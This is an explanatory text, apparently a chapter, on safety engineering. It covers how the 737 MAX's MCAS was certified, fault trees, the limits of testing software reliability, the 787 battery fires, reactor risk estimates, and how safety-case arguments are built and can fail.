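The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had built MCAS into the existing speed trim system, which had a single channel and did not compare sensors. FAA guidance allows a single failure to cause a major failure condition, so the grade gave Boeing no reason to change this design.

Boeing did grade the failure as hazardous in a more extreme part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly), where the stricter limit of one in 10 million flight hours applied. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the review by American and foreign authorities mentioned earlier, explains how Boeing met that limit. Boeing's analysis put the chance of the aircraft being in that part of the envelope at one in 1,000 and multiplied this by the chance of a malfunction.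 The malfunction itself could therefore be as common as one in 10,000 flight hours. The review's members thought Boeing had misused the one-in-1,000 figure, which comes from guidance meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

The sensors were also overlooked because Boeing had not changed them from the previous 737. Under the changed product rule, it concentrated on MCAS and the areas MCAS affected. But MCAS relied on the sensors, and a false reading that had once caused only confusing warnings could now cause MCAS to move the tail. Members of the review recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

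A higher grade would have exposed more of this. If Boeing had graded the failure as hazardous in normal flight, the failure would have had to be 100 times rarer, and Boeing would have analyzed it in more detail and had to check the software more strictly. If Boeing had graded it as catastrophic, it would have had to be 10,000 times rarer, and Boeing could not have relied on a single sensor.

Suppose a false activation happens once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major condition. Pilots would then have to save the aircraft in all but one of every 10,000 cases to keep crashes down to one in a billion hours. If they failed half the time, there would be a crash every 200,000 hours, which is 5,000 times too often.

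### The two flights

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. The captain's angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the first officer's. A repair shop had calibrated it wrongly, and nobody caught the error when installing it. The stick shaker started as the aircraft took off, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. The pilots asked air traffic control to tell them their altitude and speed.

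When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. They corrected this, and MCAS pushed again. The pushes stopped for almost two minutes while the flaps were extended again, and resumed when the pilots retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time, but only partly the last few times. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

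A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on the previous flight. After several movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and switched off the electric trim. When they switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so they switched it off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Boeing's procedure could therefore work, but even this crew had not used it at the first movement.

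On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa with 157 people aboard. The captain's angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the other sensor. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and it pushed again after they had partly corrected the first push. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, much as Boeing had assumed they would. But the stabiliser was already well out of position by then, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level.

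With the motor off, the pilots had only the manual trim wheel, which gets harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and the stabiliser moves further out of position. The recorder shows two short electric trim inputs by the pilots about half a minute before the crash, which suggests they had switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, and again nobody survived.

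### What the reviewers found

The NTSB concluded that the pilots on the three flights each responded differently, and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Its report was based on preliminary information and did not claim that the assumptions were the only cause. The combination of alerts did not prompt the crews of the two aircraft that crashed to use the runaway procedure straight away. MCAS also behaved unlike the failure they had learned to recognise. It stopped when they used their trim switches and started again a few seconds later, whereas Boeing had expected them to identify a runaway from continuous movement.

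Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual during certification, so pilots had less chance of recognising it. As a result, the FAA group that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the function either.

The four-second assumption had little evidence behind it. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a fault, often allowing one second to recognise it and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought manufacturers had turned this instruction into a prediction about airline pilots, and it found no studies that supported the numbers. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots constantly. Private pilots in several FAA studies took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to deal with a malfunction. Those studies are weak evidence about airline crews, but a NASA study of airline pilots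 also found much longer times than the guidance allows, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do about it, so their reaction times are a poor guide to those of an airline crew on an ordinary flight.

The review also found that nobody had analysed MCAS as one complete function. Boeing had described it across several documents, many of them revised from documents for the previous 737, and had reused parts of the old safety analysis without examining them closely enough. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but different groups of its staff received different information. The agency received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions appeared only in Boeing's internal documents. The House committee and the review both reported undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work for the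 FAA.

Boeing handled the 2016 change especially poorly. The company told the NTSB that pilots had reassessed the expanded MCAS in a simulator and had not changed the grade. The review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after the version that covered only high speeds. These accounts can both be true, because a simulator session is not a new safety analysis. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and saw no need to revise the assessment. It also judged that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the pilots would restore the trim each time.

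In Boeing's study of combined failures, the engineers analysed only the worst case they could think of for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. This was already catastrophic, so they did not revisit the study after adding MCAS. They therefore missed that MCAS had made a disaster possible after only one failure. This was more dangerous than the case they had studied because a single failure was much more likely than two together.

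The review's members believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They were judging a hypothetical with hindsight, after about five months' work, and their recommendations did not need to be unanimous. The gaps in the documents are stronger evidence, because identifying them doesn't require guessing what a better-informed engineer would have done.

### The redesign and its critics

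The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash and lifted the order in November 2020. The FAA (2020) says its staff spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the aircraft and made all the compliance findings on the MCAS changes themselves.

MCAS now uses both sensors, so a false reading from one will not activate it. It can activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The two flight-control computers also check each other's trim commands and shut down erroneous ones. The FAA required this cross-check after a full safety analysis found another possible but very rare computer fault that pilots would have had to correct quickly. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, proposed new training, and repaired an alert that warns when the sensors disagree, which had worked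 only on aircraft with an optional display.

The most important improvement is that the FAA now required the aircraft to be safe after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, however quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. The new training is useful, but safety no longer depends on a pilot responding correctly within four seconds.

In November 2019 Jim Marko, a manager at Canada's aviation authority, told colleagues in other countries that he thought Boeing should remove MCAS. Removing it would have ended the risk of a false activation, but the aircraft would still have needed acceptable handling near the stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had already asked the FAA to examine how the MAX stalled without help from such systems. In its own short simulator session, the review found nothing unsafe in high-speed turns with MCAS switched off. The session did not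 settle whether the aircraft was also safe at low speed without MCAS, the concern that had led Boeing to enlarge the system.

Another criticism is that two sensors are too few. The computer can detect that they disagree but not which is wrong, so it has to switch MCAS off. This is much safer than acting on a bad reading, and Boeing had graded the loss of MCAS as only minor. But a faulty sensor can still shake the captain's control column and produce conflicting airspeed readings. European regulators therefore wanted a third source of data, and Congress later made one compulsory.

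### The 2024 rule

The NTSB's recommendations included reassessing the assumptions about pilots on most passenger aircraft besides the MAX and developing "robust tools and methods" for checking them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). In August 2024 the FAA published a new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). In 2001 an advisory group had recommended updating the old requirements, and in the meantime manufacturers could keep using guidance from 1988.

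The new rule writes the main grades and the ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe into the regulations. It also covers hidden faults, such as a backup valve that has jammed without anybody knowing. If a hidden fault could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, manufacturers must eliminate it where practical. Where that isn't practical, they must limit how long it can stay hidden.

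In the accompanying guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a failure and have a reasonable chance of correcting it in time. Manufacturers should consult human-factors specialists and consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all. They should not use pilot action as a substitute for good system design. At Congress's instruction, the FAA also placed more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times.

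These changes address several of the mistakes in the MCAS assessment, but the hardest problem, predicting how pilots will respond to a failure, is still partly a matter of judgement. The FAA does not think anybody can yet calculate the probability of pilot error well enough to use in these assessments. A manufacturer may still assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warnings seem recognisable and the workload does not seem excessive. A reviewer should therefore check whether that assumption was tested with ordinary airline pilots who did not know what was coming, in a simulator that gave every alert the real failure would produce.

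## Showing that a rare failure is rare enough

After grading a failure condition, the manufacturer has to show that it is rare enough. Engineers can check a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours by running the equipment and counting the failures, but they can't run it long enough to check a limit of one in a billion hours. Instead they measure how often the components fail and calculate how often those failures would combine to cause a disaster.

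### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the event engineers want to avoid and works back to its causes. If any one of several causes could produce the event, engineers add their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. If several failures must happen together, engineers multiply the probabilities, as long as the failures are independent.

An event tree works forwards from an event such as a broken pipe, branching according to whether each safeguard works. A probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor uses event trees to set out the possible accidents and fault trees to calculate the probability that each safeguard fails. Analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in damaged fuel to get the core damage frequency.

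Suppose a plant with two diesel generators loses power from the grid once in 20 years. Each time a generator is needed, it has a 0.6% chance of failing to start and a 0.4% chance of a jammed circuit breaker. Both generators draw on one tank, and the fuel is contaminated one time in 2,000 when they are needed. If neither generator works, the staff have a few hours to restore power before the reactor overheats, and they fail one time in ten.

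| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One generator fails by itself | 0.006 + 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Both generators fail separately | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| No emergency power, including bad fuel | 0.0001 + 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Grid and emergency power both lost | 0.05 a year × 0.0006 | 0.00003 a year |
| Staff fail to restore power in time | 0.00003 a year × 0.1 | 0.000003 a year |

The first three rows are a fault tree and the last two are an event tree. The result is about one accident in 330,000 years, well below the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 years. But this covers only one accident sequence, and a real assessment has to add up many.

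The inputs also vary in quality. The plant can test its generators every month, but the figure for the staff is mostly a judgement. To catch causes the tree leaves out, engineers also carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they work upwards from the parts, asking how each could fail and what would happen next.

### What independence buys

Engineers usually calculate very small failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the channels fail together once in 100 million demands (10⁻⁸).

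Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a technician setting both sensors wrongly. These shared failures happen once in 200,000 demands (0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶). The pair then fails 500 times as often as in the first calculation, and almost all of its failures come from shared causes.

If the shared fraction stayed at 5%, making each channel ten times more reliable would make this pair only ten times more reliable, whereas an independent pair would become 100 times more reliable. Reducing the shared fraction is often more useful, so designers put channels in separate rooms, give them separate power supplies and buy them from different manufacturers. The shared fraction is difficult to measure because good channels rarely fail together, so analysts may have to use an estimate from other equipment.

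Software makes the problem worse, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs. One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions and let the computer take a majority vote. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. They consider three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the rate could be as high as once in 100 hours.

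In the best-known experiment on this, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still see clear evidence that separate versions give some improvement over a single version. But an engineer can't multiply the versions' failure rates to get the probability that they all fail together.

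Testing can't show whether very reliable programs fail independently either. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

### How long a test would take

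A test without failures can rule out only failure rates high enough that a failure would probably have occurred during the test. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it survives T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T.

Demonstrating that a failure rate is below a limit of one in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. One machine running continuously would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If that fleet flew for 25 years without the failure, the airlines would have shown only that the rate was below one in 25 million hours, which is 40 times the limit.

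Butler and Finelli, at NASA, looked for ways around this. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 after programmers had removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time.

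A reactor's shutdown system is a more promising case, because it acts only when something goes wrong. Showing that it fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible with a simulator. But the simulated emergencies must resemble real ones, and whether they do is again a matter of judgement.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the targets to levels they can test or give up on measuring whether software meets them. They also predicted that disasters would become more frequent unless design methods changed greatly. That prediction looks too gloomy for airliners, which have become safer while carrying far more software. But this safety record came after the aircraft were approved, so regulators could not have used it as evidence for approval.

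Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by considering several kinds of evidence, including tests, models of redundant systems and good engineering practice. Combining them supports a stronger claim than any one does alone, but not the strictest claims. The paper's argument is mainly about what engineers can demonstrate, since a program could easily be reliable enough without anybody being able to prove it.

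### Adding earlier evidence to a test

The three-billion-hour figure assumes that testers know nothing about the system except the test results. In practice they may also have a mathematical proof that part of the code meets its specification, or data from years of running an older version. They can use Bayesian statistics to express this evidence as a prior probability and then update it with the test results.

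Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program has no dangerous flaw, and think any flaw would cause a failure once in 100,000 hours. They then run the program for a million hours without a failure, perhaps on 100 machines for 14 months. A flawed program would almost certainly have failed by then. Allowing for the small chance that a flaw remains, the average risk falls to about one failure in 20 billion hours, which easily meets the target.

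But if the flaw would cause a failure only once in 10 million hours, a flawed program would probably have passed the test too. The engineers should now be about 91% sure that the program is sound, barely more than before, and the average risk is still nine times the limit. To meet the limit, they would have needed to be about 99% sure before the test.

The Bayesian reply is therefore right that engineers can justify more confidence than the test hours alone suggest. It works well for flaws that show up fairly often. For very rare flaws, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the test, and few engineers can explain why they are 99% sure instead of 90%. An engineer who starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible should expect, after a million hours without a failure, only an even chance of getting through the next million without one.

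Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* says that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". A Bayesian calculation is still useful because engineers must write down their prior confidence, and a reviewer can then ask where it came from.

### Software assurance levels

Aviation regulators mostly judge software by how carefully the manufacturer developed it, rather than by how often it will fail. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the FAA accepts as one way to show compliance. It sets five software levels, based on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to.

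| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage of the code |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The objectives include reviewing the requirements, tracing the code back to them and controlling changes. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check more of the work.

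To illustrate the last column, suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C, the tests must run each line of this code at least once. At level B, they must include a case where the program allows reverse thrust and one where it blocks it. At level A, they must also show that each unmet condition blocks reverse thrust on its own, so a test in which the aircraft is flying and the lever is untouched would not be enough.

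This work gives good evidence that the developers were careful and that the program meets its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. MCAS, for example, was dangerous because of what Boeing had designed it to do, and a perfectly coded version would have been just as dangerous.

No one can convert an assurance level into a failure rate either. A catastrophic condition must be 100 times rarer than a hazardous one, but level A has only two more objectives than level B, plus some stricter checking. Nobody has shown that this extra work makes failures 100 times rarer. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because no method had been found whose results deserved confidence. IEC 61508, a standard used in other industries, does recommend statistical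 testing, but it states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

As a result, the numbers in an aircraft's fault tree usually cover hardware failures, while software is given an assurance level instead of an error rate. So a calculated rate of one in a billion for a computer-controlled function can leave out the chance that the program is wrong. Leaving it out is probably better than inventing a figure, but a reader who sees only the final number could easily miss the omission.

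### The Boeing 787 battery

Hardware calculations can also go badly wrong, as Boeing found with the 787. The plane was due to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. These are more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the batteries, one of which required a design that ruled out thermal runaway.

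Each 787 had two identical eight-cell batteries. Boeing classified a battery releasing smoke as hazardous and one that also caught fire as catastrophic. It believed that only overcharging could cause a fire and required protection that would make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing predicted that a cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours.

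On 7 January 2013, smoke and flames came from a battery in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the chance of two such events in that time was less than one in 10,000. The FAA grounded the US-registered 787s.

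The prediction came from about 14,000 industrial cells made by the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. By the 3/T rule, that many cells would need to run for only about two years without a failure to support the predicted rate, if they worked under the same conditions as the cells in a 787. The NTSB accepted that the method was consistent with industry practice, but it found no documented comparison of industrial and aircraft use. Industrial cells do not go through repeated changes of altitude, for example, and no amount of running time could reveal a failure that only the conditions in an aircraft would cause.

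Boeing also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to its neighbours. In November 2006 GS Yuasa had driven a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but didn't vent. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would produce some smoke that the ventilation could handle, but no fire.

The NTSB found several problems with relying on this test. GS Yuasa had used a single battery of an early design, at the temperature of a typical flight rather than the battery's 70 °C limit. The battery also wasn't electrically grounded, although it would be in the aircraft. After the fires, the NTSB and a testing company repeated the test at 70 °C, and the runaway spread to every cell.

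Japanese investigators tested three more batteries. The runaway spread in both grounded batteries, one of which was at only 30 °C, but not in the third, which was ungrounded and also at 30 °C. The original result may therefore have been correct for the battery on the bench but revealed little about a battery in an aircraft.

There had been other warnings. A development battery caught fire while charging in November 2006, and investigators suspected a short circuit inside a cell. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the electrical system. The runaway did not spread, but the test had not been designed to show whether it could.

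Boeing's safety assessment never stated the assumption that a thermal runaway would not spread, so reviewers were less likely to challenge it. Neither the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA nor the FAA's own engineers noticed the omission when they reviewed the assessment. The NTSB found that the certification documents did not clearly connect each special condition to the relevant assumptions, design requirements and tests. With a clearer record, the FAA would have been more likely to see that nobody had planned a certification test for thermal runaway.

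The gap also made the one-in-a-billion figure for overcharging much less useful. Boeing may have calculated that part of the fault tree correctly, but the tree omitted the kind of failure that led to the Boston fire. The NTSB thought Boeing had so little evidence that it should have assumed a runaway could spread and designed for that possibility.

Boeing did so afterwards by adding insulation between the cells and putting each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes another battery incident a year later at Narita airport, where a technician saw white smoke coming from under a parked 787. The batteries could evidently still fail, but the redesigned aircraft's safety depended much less on such failures being rare.

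### How much weight reactor figures can bear

Westinghouse calculated that its AP1000 reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 2.4 million years and a large release of radioactive material about once in 27 million years. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that nobody can know such figures with nearly the confidence governments place in them.

They accept that all engineering involves judgement. But a mistaken belief about car engines soon shows up in thousands of breakdowns, and engineers correct it. Reactors are too few, and their designs too varied, to check a failure rate of one in millions of years against experience, so analysts calculate it from tests and models of the parts. The result is right only if the analysts have understood almost everything correctly, including how steel will corrode and how staff will behave decades later.

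If there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed something that would raise the AP1000's true core damage frequency to once in 10,000 years, that possibility alone adds one in a million per year to the average risk, more than twice the calculated figure. Relying on the calculation therefore requires being much more than 99% sure that they missed nothing so serious. Engineers do sometimes miss serious problems, as they did with the 787's battery.

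Downer and Ramana also describe a dispute over the AP1000's shield building, the concrete and steel structure around the reactor's containment vessel. John Ma, an NRC structural engineer, objected that the type of wall section planned for 60% of the building had failed an agreed test for brittleness. The NRC replied that the test was not meant for this new kind of wall, and that earthquakes would mainly load the wall in another direction. Westinghouse could not perform a second test in its laboratory, so the NRC accepted computer models with cautious margins. Ma doubted that the models suited such an irregular structure, but the NRC approved the design.

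This doesn't show that the building is weak, and Downer and Ramana allow that the AP1000 may be safer than other reactors. They also say serious accidents have been far more frequent than officially predicted, but the record of older reactors is weak evidence that the figure for a new design is wrong. Their better evidence is that the NRC and regulators in different countries have reached different conclusions about the same reactors or the same evidence.

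The main reply is that risk assessment is most useful for finding and ranking weaknesses. Downer and Ramana report that some of the NRC's leading experts privately say much the same and prefer to use the method to compare designs. In 1978, an expert panel led by Harold Lewis criticised the NRC for greatly understating the uncertainty in its early figures, but also recommended using the method more widely.

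The two generators show why a ranking can be more trustworthy than the total. Bad fuel causes five-sixths of emergency power failures. Giving each generator its own tank would prevent most of the failures, while adding a third generator to the same tank would prevent only about a sixth. Separate tanks would still be the better choice if the grid failed ten times as often as expected, because that error affects both options equally.

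*Safe Enough?*, a history of American nuclear regulation, argues that gradual improvements in risk assessment have made plants safer and more efficient. A *Book Review* on LessWrong expresses uncertainty about how much of this to believe, and suggests that the argument may give too much credit to "a bunch of shaky numbers". The benefit is plausible, because analysts who look for weaknesses will usually find some, but it is hard to separate from the effects of other improvements operators made over the same years.

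A ranking is also only as complete as the tree. If both generators stand in a basement that can flood and the tree leaves out floods, separate fuel tanks will rank as the best improvement, even though the plant needs a generator on higher ground. Downer and Ramana's strongest practical complaint is that American authorities prepare emergency plans for minor leaks but not for the worst accidents, because they consider those too unlikely. A low calculated frequency is a poor reason to leave out plans for the worst accidents, since people would need them most if the calculation were wrong.

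## Writing a safety case and testing its argument

A regulator who receives a calculated accident frequency also needs reasons to believe it and to expect that staff will do what the calculation assumes. In civil aviation, several companies share the job of providing these reasons. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the manufacturer argues that the design is safe, the maintenance organisation answers for the upkeep, and the airline answers for the flying. This works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions. The operator of a British military aircraft or nuclear plant has to cover design, maintenance and operation together in a safety case.

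### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that the operator wants others to accept, such as "the fuel will not leak radioactive material in normal operation". The evidence is the tests, calculations and records that support the claim, and the argument explains why they are enough. Engineers who know a plant well often leave out the argument because the link between the evidence and the claim seems obvious to them.

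Authors have to break large claims into smaller ones before anyone can test them. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each kind of statement its own shape and links each claim, or "goal", to its support with arrows. The table describes a small GSN diagram for the previous section's plant, which has two diesel generators in case the grid fails.

| Element | Shape | Content |
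|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | The cooling pumps will have power if the grid fails |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The reactor is at full power, and the grid may be off for three days |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about capacity, shared faults and upkeep |
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | One generator can run all the pumps |
| Evidence for goal 1 | Circle | A one-hour test with a single generator |
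| Goal 2 | Rectangle | No single fault will stop both generators |
| Evidence for goal 2 | Circle | Drawings that show the generators in separate rooms |
| Goal 3 | Rectangle | Staff keep both generators ready to start |
| Evidence for goal 3 | Circle | Records of monthly start tests |
| Assumption | Oval | Floodwater will not reach the generators |

A reader can now see what each piece of evidence is for and which claims would lose support if it were wrong. This argument has several serious flaws, but they are easier to find here than in 400 pages of prose.

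Evidence should include activities as well as documents. In an example from the Military Aviation Authority, a squadron claims that its pilots have flown recently enough to be competent and offers their logbooks as evidence. But the logbooks support this claim only if somebody keeps them up to date, so the squadron also needs evidence that supervisors check them every month.

Authors who settle the argument first know what evidence to look for, while those who start with whatever documents they already have will probably end up with the best argument those documents allow. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped to develop GSN, calls one result the "apologetic safety case", in which the authors explain why it is all right that something doesn't quite work as intended. This is especially common when they start the safety case after the design is finished, because changing the design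 is then very expensive.

### What British nuclear regulation requires

Licence condition 23 connects the safety case to the daily running of a nuclear plant. The operator must produce an adequate case, identify the limits and conditions that safety depends on (known as operating rules), and keep within them. For the two generators, a rule might require the reactor to shut down if either has been out of service for more than three days.

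Inspectors judge the result against ONR's safety assessment principles, which are guidance, not law. Eight of them cover how a safety case is produced, its content and qualities, its upkeep through the life of the plant, and who owns it. Under ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors that took effect in June 2026, the operator should identify every significant fault and hazard, and point out where its own case is optimistic, uncertain or weak. It can pay a contractor to do some of the work, but it must understand the case well enough to use it, and the people who run and maintain the plant should help to prepare it. ONR does not require GSN or any other format.

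The guide also contains ONR's first expectations about artificial intelligence in safety cases. An operator that uses AI to draft text, build arguments or carry out safety analysis should say where and how it did so, and must satisfy itself that the material is fit for its purpose.

In the generic design assessment, ONR applies the same broad principles to a reactor vendor that has no site or licence. The vendor can't yet offer evidence about the staff who will run the plant or the sea beside it, so it has to make assumptions. ONR expects the safety case to record any assumption that matters at a later stage. Otherwise the future operator may, for example, plan for three people in the control room when the design depends on four.

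### Putting numbers on ALARP

Under ALARP, an operator can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. The Court of Appeal explained this test in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed.

Suppose the operator considers separate fuel tanks for the two generators. On the figures in the previous section, this would cut the frequency of the accident from about 3 in a million a year to about 0.6 in a million a year. Over the plant's remaining 40 years, the chance of this accident would fall by roughly 1 in 10,000. If the accident would do £40 billion of harm, counting deaths, evacuation and clean-up, the second tank is worth about £4 million.

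If the tank costs £6 million, or one and a half times the benefit, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP still requires it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate. If fitting the tank means rebuilding the generator hall for £200 million, or 50 times the benefit, the operator can fairly refuse. At £30 million, the two sides could argue for a long time because the law sets no number for "grossly".

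This comparison depends on the estimated accident frequency. If the grid failed ten times as often as the operator expected, the tank would be worth £40 million, and the £30 million version would pass even the ordinary test. ONR's symptoms of a poor case therefore include using risk calculations to justify "doing nothing" without mentioning their limitations. Inspectors also look at good practice elsewhere. If similar plants all have separate tanks, an operator will struggle to defend a shared one with a calculation.

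The timing of the comparison also affects the answer. A second tank might have cost £1 million when the plant was still being designed, so an operator that delays the comparison can make a cheap precaution look grossly expensive. ONR warns inspectors about ALARP arguments that operators have "bolted on" after making their decisions.

Others worry that the system requires too much. In 2025 the British government asked a taskforce to propose radical reforms to nuclear regulation that would help the industry build without compromising safety. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the taskforce's leader, Fingleton (2025), blamed regulation for part of the industry's high costs. ONR accepts at least that operators can combine pessimistic assumptions until the overall result is unreasonable.

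### How the argument fails

The generator argument leaves out the hazard of a shared fuel tank. Both generators draw on the same tank, so goal 2 is false even though the drawings show two separate rooms. Flooding appears in the diagram, but only as an unsupported assumption. According to the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has found both problems in real safety cases, along with assertions in place of argument, data of uncertain origin, and poor treatment of software and human behaviour.

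Some of the evidence is sound but does not support the claim it is cited for. A one-hour test can't show that a generator will run for three days, because it may overheat or clog its filters over the longer run. Monthly start tests show only that the generators start. A reviewer who checks only that every claim has a document attached would miss these gaps.

Circular claims are harder to spot because their parts may be in different documents. An operator might decide not to inspect a fuel pipe because the maintenance plan lists it as low-risk, while the risk assessment lists it as low-risk because nobody has reported a defect. William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease included circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence in their 2006 taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, which drew partly on a survey of real cases.

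People often leave out evidence without being dishonest. If a manager asks an engineer to show that the generators are reliable, she may collect records of 200 successful starts and set aside three failures as "maintenance problems". Every record in her file is accurate. But if the manager had asked why the generators might not start, she would have begun with the failures.

A diagram can hide these problems as well as reveal them. Kelly warns about the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", linked by an arrow to a hazard log whose contents are messier. The word "identified" also means the claim can be true even if the authors missed a hazard. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) describes GSN drawings several yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

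The top claim may also address how a project manages safety when it should address whether the system is safe. The stated purpose of the MoD's *Tornado Safety Case* (2004), for an RAF combat aircraft, was to document the reasoning behind the project's safety management arrangements and each organisation's part in them. Good arrangements make a safe aircraft more likely, but a team can describe them accurately without having examined parts such as the fuel pipes.

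### Leveson's objection and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, thinks the engineer with her 200 successful starts is typical. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice evidence in favour and explain away evidence against, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather they assumed the system was dangerous and looked for ways it could cause an accident, as engineers do in a hazard analysis.

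A safety case needs a hazard analysis anyway, because a team can't argue that it has controlled the hazards without first looking for them. This only partly answers Leveson, since the same team often does the analysis and writes the case. A team that expects to conclude that the system is safe may well do a lenient analysis.

John Rushby of SRI International and Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, accept that the bias is a danger. To counter it, they propose in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that safety case writers search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The writers record and investigate each defeater, then answer it, change the design or the claim, or admit that some doubt remains. They should stop only when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock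 and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University developed a similar method, in which confidence grows as engineers eliminate reasons for doubt.

For goal 2, the first defeater might be "both generators could receive bad fuel". The drawings of the rooms don't rule this out, so the authors would have to look at the tank. For goal 1, a defeater is "the test lasted only an hour", and the remedy is a longer test.

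The search for defeaters is a clear improvement, because a reviewer can see which doubts the authors considered and ask about the missing ones. But people won't list flooding as a defeater if they never think of it. A team that must deliver an approval on a tight deadline can also fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer. The method therefore depends on giving the search to somebody who has enough time and gains nothing from a quick approval.

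### Whether safety cases work

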